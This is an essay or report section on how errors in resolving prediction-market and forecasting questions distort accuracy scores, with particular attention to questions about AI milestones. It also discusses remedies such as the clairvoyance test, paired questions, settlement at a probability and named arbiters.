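Strict terms tend to produce wrong "no" verdicts because a success has to pass every condition. Missing a condition can't turn a failure into a "yes". Suppose a question has five conditions besides the achievement itself, and a genuine success has a 95% chance of meeting each one independently. It meets all five only 77% of the time (0.95⁵), so 23% of successes resolve as "no".

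Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes an example from outside AI. In January 2026, the United States bombed Venezuela, captured its president and announced that it would run the country. Polymarket's invasion question resolved to "no" because its terms required an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela".

Missing evidence has a similar effect. A resolver who finds no report of an event usually records a "no", which is reasonable for something every newspaper would cover. Bosse and colleagues found that their agents made mistakes this way on obscure official matters, such as additions to a sanctions list. But a large share of "no" verdicts does not by itself indicate bias. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, report that 74% of Polymarket's yes-or-no markets resolved to no, but many of these markets are about unlikely events.

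Mistaken verdicts tend to be "yes" when the terms are loose or one qualifying report is enough. A bet can usually resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline, so each doubtful claim of success is another chance for a mistake. If 20 false claims appear in a year and the resolver has a 2% chance of accepting each one, the chance of a wrong "yes" is 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

Manipulation can have the same result. Astral Codex Ten describes a Polymarket question on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, which relied on maps by the Institute for the Study of War. Hours before the deadline, someone changed the map to show a Russian advance that had not happened, and the market paid out as yes. An AI company that reports its own benchmark score to a market with money at stake has a similar opportunity.

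Verdict errors that all go in the same direction favour one side of the argument about AI progress. Suppose each milestone has a 50% chance of success, and an optimist always forecasts 80% while a pessimist always forecasts 20%. With correct verdicts, both have an expected Brier score of 0.34. If one success in five is wrongly resolved as "no", only 40% of the questions resolve to "yes". The optimist's expected score then worsens to 0.40 and the pessimist's improves to 0.28, although their forecasts are equally far from the true 50%.

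Anyone who knows the error rates can correct for this. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, use separate rates for the two kinds of mistake. Let e₁ be the share of true successes recorded as "no" and e₀ the share of failures recorded as "yes". When the verdict is yes, the corrected score is

[(1 − e₀) × (score if yes) − e₁ × (score if no)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

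When the verdict is "no", the two scores swap places in the formula, and so do the two error rates. In the example, e₁ = 0.2 and e₀ = 0. The optimist's score becomes −0.11 for a "yes" and stays at 0.64 for a "no", while the pessimist's becomes 0.79 for a "yes" and stays at 0.04 for a "no". Both forecasters again average 0.34.

The correction makes each score noisier. The gap between the optimist's two possible scores grows from 0.60 to 0.75, so it takes about 56% more questions to measure the average as precisely. The correction also requires an estimate of the error rates. Nobody has a good one for AI milestones, and a wrong estimate would introduce a new bias.

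### Prices that include a forecast of the verdict

A trader who buys "yes" gets paid only if AI reaches the milestone and the resolver accepts the result. If AI has a 70% chance of reaching the milestone, and the resolver then has a 43% chance of accepting the result, the contract is worth 0.70 × 0.43 = 30 cents. These were roughly the figures before the 2025 olympiad. Someone who reads the price as a forecast of AI's abilities will think the traders gave AI only a 30% chance of reaching the milestone. If AI then reaches it, a 30% forecast has a Brier score of 0.49, while the traders' real belief of 70% would have scored 0.09.

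The price alone does not show the two beliefs separately, because 40% × 75% also gives 30 cents. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) notes that on exchanges where token holders settle disputes, casual readers take the price for a pure probability. The confusion is greatest once a dispute has begun. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) found 2,358 disputed markets on Polymarket, and trading continued within 24 hours in nearly all of them. By then people are mostly betting on the ruling, so a study of how well markets forecast events should use prices from before the dispute.

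Delay lowers prices too. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) models a contract's price as its expected payout, discounted for the wait. If traders want a return of 5% a year, a contract certain to pay one dollar in a year sells for about 95 cents, which looks like a 5% chance that it won't pay.

Ranking forecasters by profit instead of accuracy score does not avoid the problem, because the verdict also decides who gets paid. Profit is not a reliable measure of accuracy even when every verdict is right. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 60% and a market price of 50 cents. A forecaster who says 90% is further from the truth than the market, but makes an average of 10 cents per contract.

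### Several questions, one event

A single US strike on Iran on 28 February 2026 settled 18 of Polymarket's contracts as "yes", according to Fan and colleagues. A trader who was right about all 18 had therefore made closer to one correct prediction than 18.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this, which *What a Shorter Contest Really Costs* (2026) applies to esports. If the results of N questions have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth

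N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent questions. With ρ = 0.5, ten questions about the same olympiad are worth 1.8 independent ones. Adding more helps very little, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2. Telling the Future's *The forecasting proficiency test* says it takes around 100 separate questions to tell forecasters apart reliably. If the questions came in groups of ten like these, it would take 550.

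Disputes make the problem worse because related questions often share their wording. If ten of a forecaster's 100 questions contain the same clause and a resolver misreads it, one mistake produces ten wrong verdicts.

Accuracy scores also reward gambling when many questions depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a series of coin flips in which a single hidden event determines whether every coin has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of heads. The best forecast for each flip is 50%, which scores −0.69 on average. Someone who always says two-thirds scores −0.64 if the hidden event goes one way and −0.87 if it goes the other. That is worse on average, but in a long contest the gambler has about an even chance of beating the forecaster who says 50%. Rapid progress in language models could be the hidden event behind many AI benchmark questions, and a forecaster who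 happened to assume it would then look unusually skilled.

### Deadlines that hide near misses

On 14 January 2026, Polymarket's contract on a US strike against Iran by 31 January reached 78 cents. It resolved to no, and the strike came four weeks after the deadline. A 78% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.61, the same as if the strike had never happened. In the Shodan bet on Go, a miss of about a year likewise counted simply as a failure.

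Fan and colleagues show how to recover the lost information when a market lists several deadlines. They read all the prices on one day as a single forecast of the date, then split its logarithmic score into a part for whether the event happens and a part for when. A week before the strike, the prices implied a 20% chance by 28 February, 63% by 31 March and 75% by 31 December. Using these three prices, the score in bits is:

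- Whether: log₂ 0.75 = −0.42
- When: log₂ (0.20 / 0.75) = −1.91
- Total: log₂ 0.20 = −2.32

Traders mostly expected a strike but got the date wrong, and that error accounts for 82% of the penalty. Someone who scored only the February contract would conclude that traders had thought a strike unlikely.

Across 338 groups of contracts on conflicts, only about an eighth of the information in the prices concerned timing, and the estimate is so uncertain that the true share could be zero. Yet traders won and lost more money on timing ($836 million) than on whether the events would happen ($662 million). Prices were much more accurate when the date was known in advance. One day ahead, they favoured the right answer for all 51 central-bank decisions in the study, but for only 56% of the unscheduled events. If the same holds for AI, questions tied to a yearly contest should test forecasters more fairly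 than questions about when a company will release a model.

### Results achieved in secret

Google DeepMind kept AlphaGo's first win over a professional secret for 110 days. If every AI result stayed secret for that long, and successes were equally likely on any day of the year, 110 / 365 = 30% of the year's successes would still be secret on 31 December, and a resolver would record them as "no". A forecaster who had given a success a 90% probability would have an expected Brier score of 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.25, no better than the score from always forecasting 50%. With a 30-day delay, the expected score would be about 0.08.

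A question writer can avoid these wrong verdicts by asking whether a result will be public by the deadline, but forecasters then also have to predict when companies will announce their results. Fan and colleagues date each event by the first public report, which works well for air strikes because the news usually appears within hours. The same method could misdate AI results by months.

### Annulled questions

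Annulling close cases can change which forecaster scores better. Suppose that 8 of 100 questions are close cases and that lower scores are better. One forecaster averages 0.10 on the 92 clear questions and 0.40 on the 8 close ones. Another averages 0.11 and 0.20. Over all 100 questions, the second forecaster scores better, at 0.117 against 0.124. If the resolver annuls the close cases, the first scores better, at 0.10 against 0.11.

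Bosse and colleagues put Metaculus' historical annulment rate at about 8%, so this number is realistic. It is less realistic to assume that all the annulled questions are close cases. When their expert checked 100 questions, three needed annulling, all because data was unavailable. One of those gaps came from a US government shutdown, which was unrelated to how hard the question was. A forecasting site could show how much its annulments matter by publishing the forecasts on annulled questions and the reason for each annulment.

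### Remedies and what they cost

A question passes the *clairvoyance test* if someone who could see the whole future, but could not ask the question's author anything, would be able to resolve it. According to FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, "Will Waymo expand to London?" fails because "expand" could mean an announcement, permission to run tests or the first ride for a paying customer. These events could be months apart.

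The test is easy to apply, but writing a question that passes it can take a lot of work. Bosse and colleagues kept only 1,499 of 14,073 draft questions after checking for ambiguity, quality and duplicates, and outside forecasters still rejected 8% of a sample as ambiguous or flawed. Longer rules are harder to read, and each added condition can disqualify a genuine success. A question can also pass the test and still be about the wrong thing. A clairvoyant could easily have resolved Polymarket's 2025 olympiad market to no, but that answer would not have shown whether AI could solve the problems.

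*Paired questions* deal with that weakness. An author can ask whether any AI will reach a gold-medal score and, separately, whether a public system will do so within the students' time limit. Dividing the strict price by the loose one gives the chance that a success will meet the extra conditions, as with the olympiad prices above. This works only if every result that satisfies the strict question also satisfies the loose one. Both markets also need enough traders. If each price could be off by five cents, the 43% could be anything from 33% to 54%. Because one event may settle both questions, a forecaster should not get full credit twice.

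*Settlement at a probability* avoids a choice between "yes", "no" and annulment. The Manifold post *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* suggests that when something partly happened, the creator can decide that it "counts as 75% YES". A contract then pays 75 cents. An accuracy score can use the 75% in two ways. A forecast of 90% scores (0.90 − 0.75)² = 0.02 if the score measures the distance to 75%, but 0.21 if it is a weighted average of the scores for "yes" and "no". The difference between the two methods is the same for everyone who answered that question, so it does not change their ranking. But it does affect comparisons between people who answered different questions, so a site has to choose one method and keep to it.

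The disadvantage of settling a question at a percentage is that people can argue over 75% or 60% as easily as over "yes" or "no". Forecasters who expect many intermediate settlements also have a reason to keep their forecasts nearer 50%. Not every exchange can settle at such percentages. Polymarket's system allows only "yes", "no" or an even split.

A named arbiter settles cases that no one foresaw. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for less than $100 by the end of 2021. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what counted as "regularly" or as a restaurant. They needed an arbiter, according to *Types of specification problems in forecasting*. Naming one in 2016 would have let both men ask what these words meant before they knew which reading would help them.

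Human judgement takes time, and the judge can be wrong. Astral Codex Ten describes a vote by UMA token holders on a mineral deal between the United States and Ukraine. With two minutes left, a Polymarket employee recommended the correct answer, "no", but it was too late to change the result, so the company switched its recommendation to the wrong answer. Kalshi's employees also questionably settled a market on the size of the Oscars' audience using a newspaper's first figure, which the newspaper replaced the next day.

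AI resolvers are faster than people, but several agents can make the same mistake. In Bosse and colleagues' test, three agents based on one model would not have annulled any questions. Checking by hand took an average of 13 minutes per question, or about 325 hours for the full set. Checking 100 questions this way would take about 22 hours and give a rough error rate, which an analyst could use in Liu and Chen's correction. For a few important AI milestones, it is worth having a person check every verdict.

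Small disputes matter less when forecasters predict a *continuous score* instead of a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose an AI scores 35 points on an olympiad, exactly enough for gold. A forecaster who gave gold a 20% chance has a Brier score of 0.64. If the graders take off one point, the AI misses gold and the Brier score falls to 0.04. A forecaster who predicted 30 points is off by five before the change and four after it. But a number may not answer the question people care about, such as whether AI has matched the best students. Benchmark scores also bunch up near 100%, where a difference of two points can mean much more than it does at 50%.

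Using a continuous score also doesn't settle which result counts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 98.6% with another. Someone who had predicted 80% would have been about 17 points too high by the first result and about 19 too low by the second.
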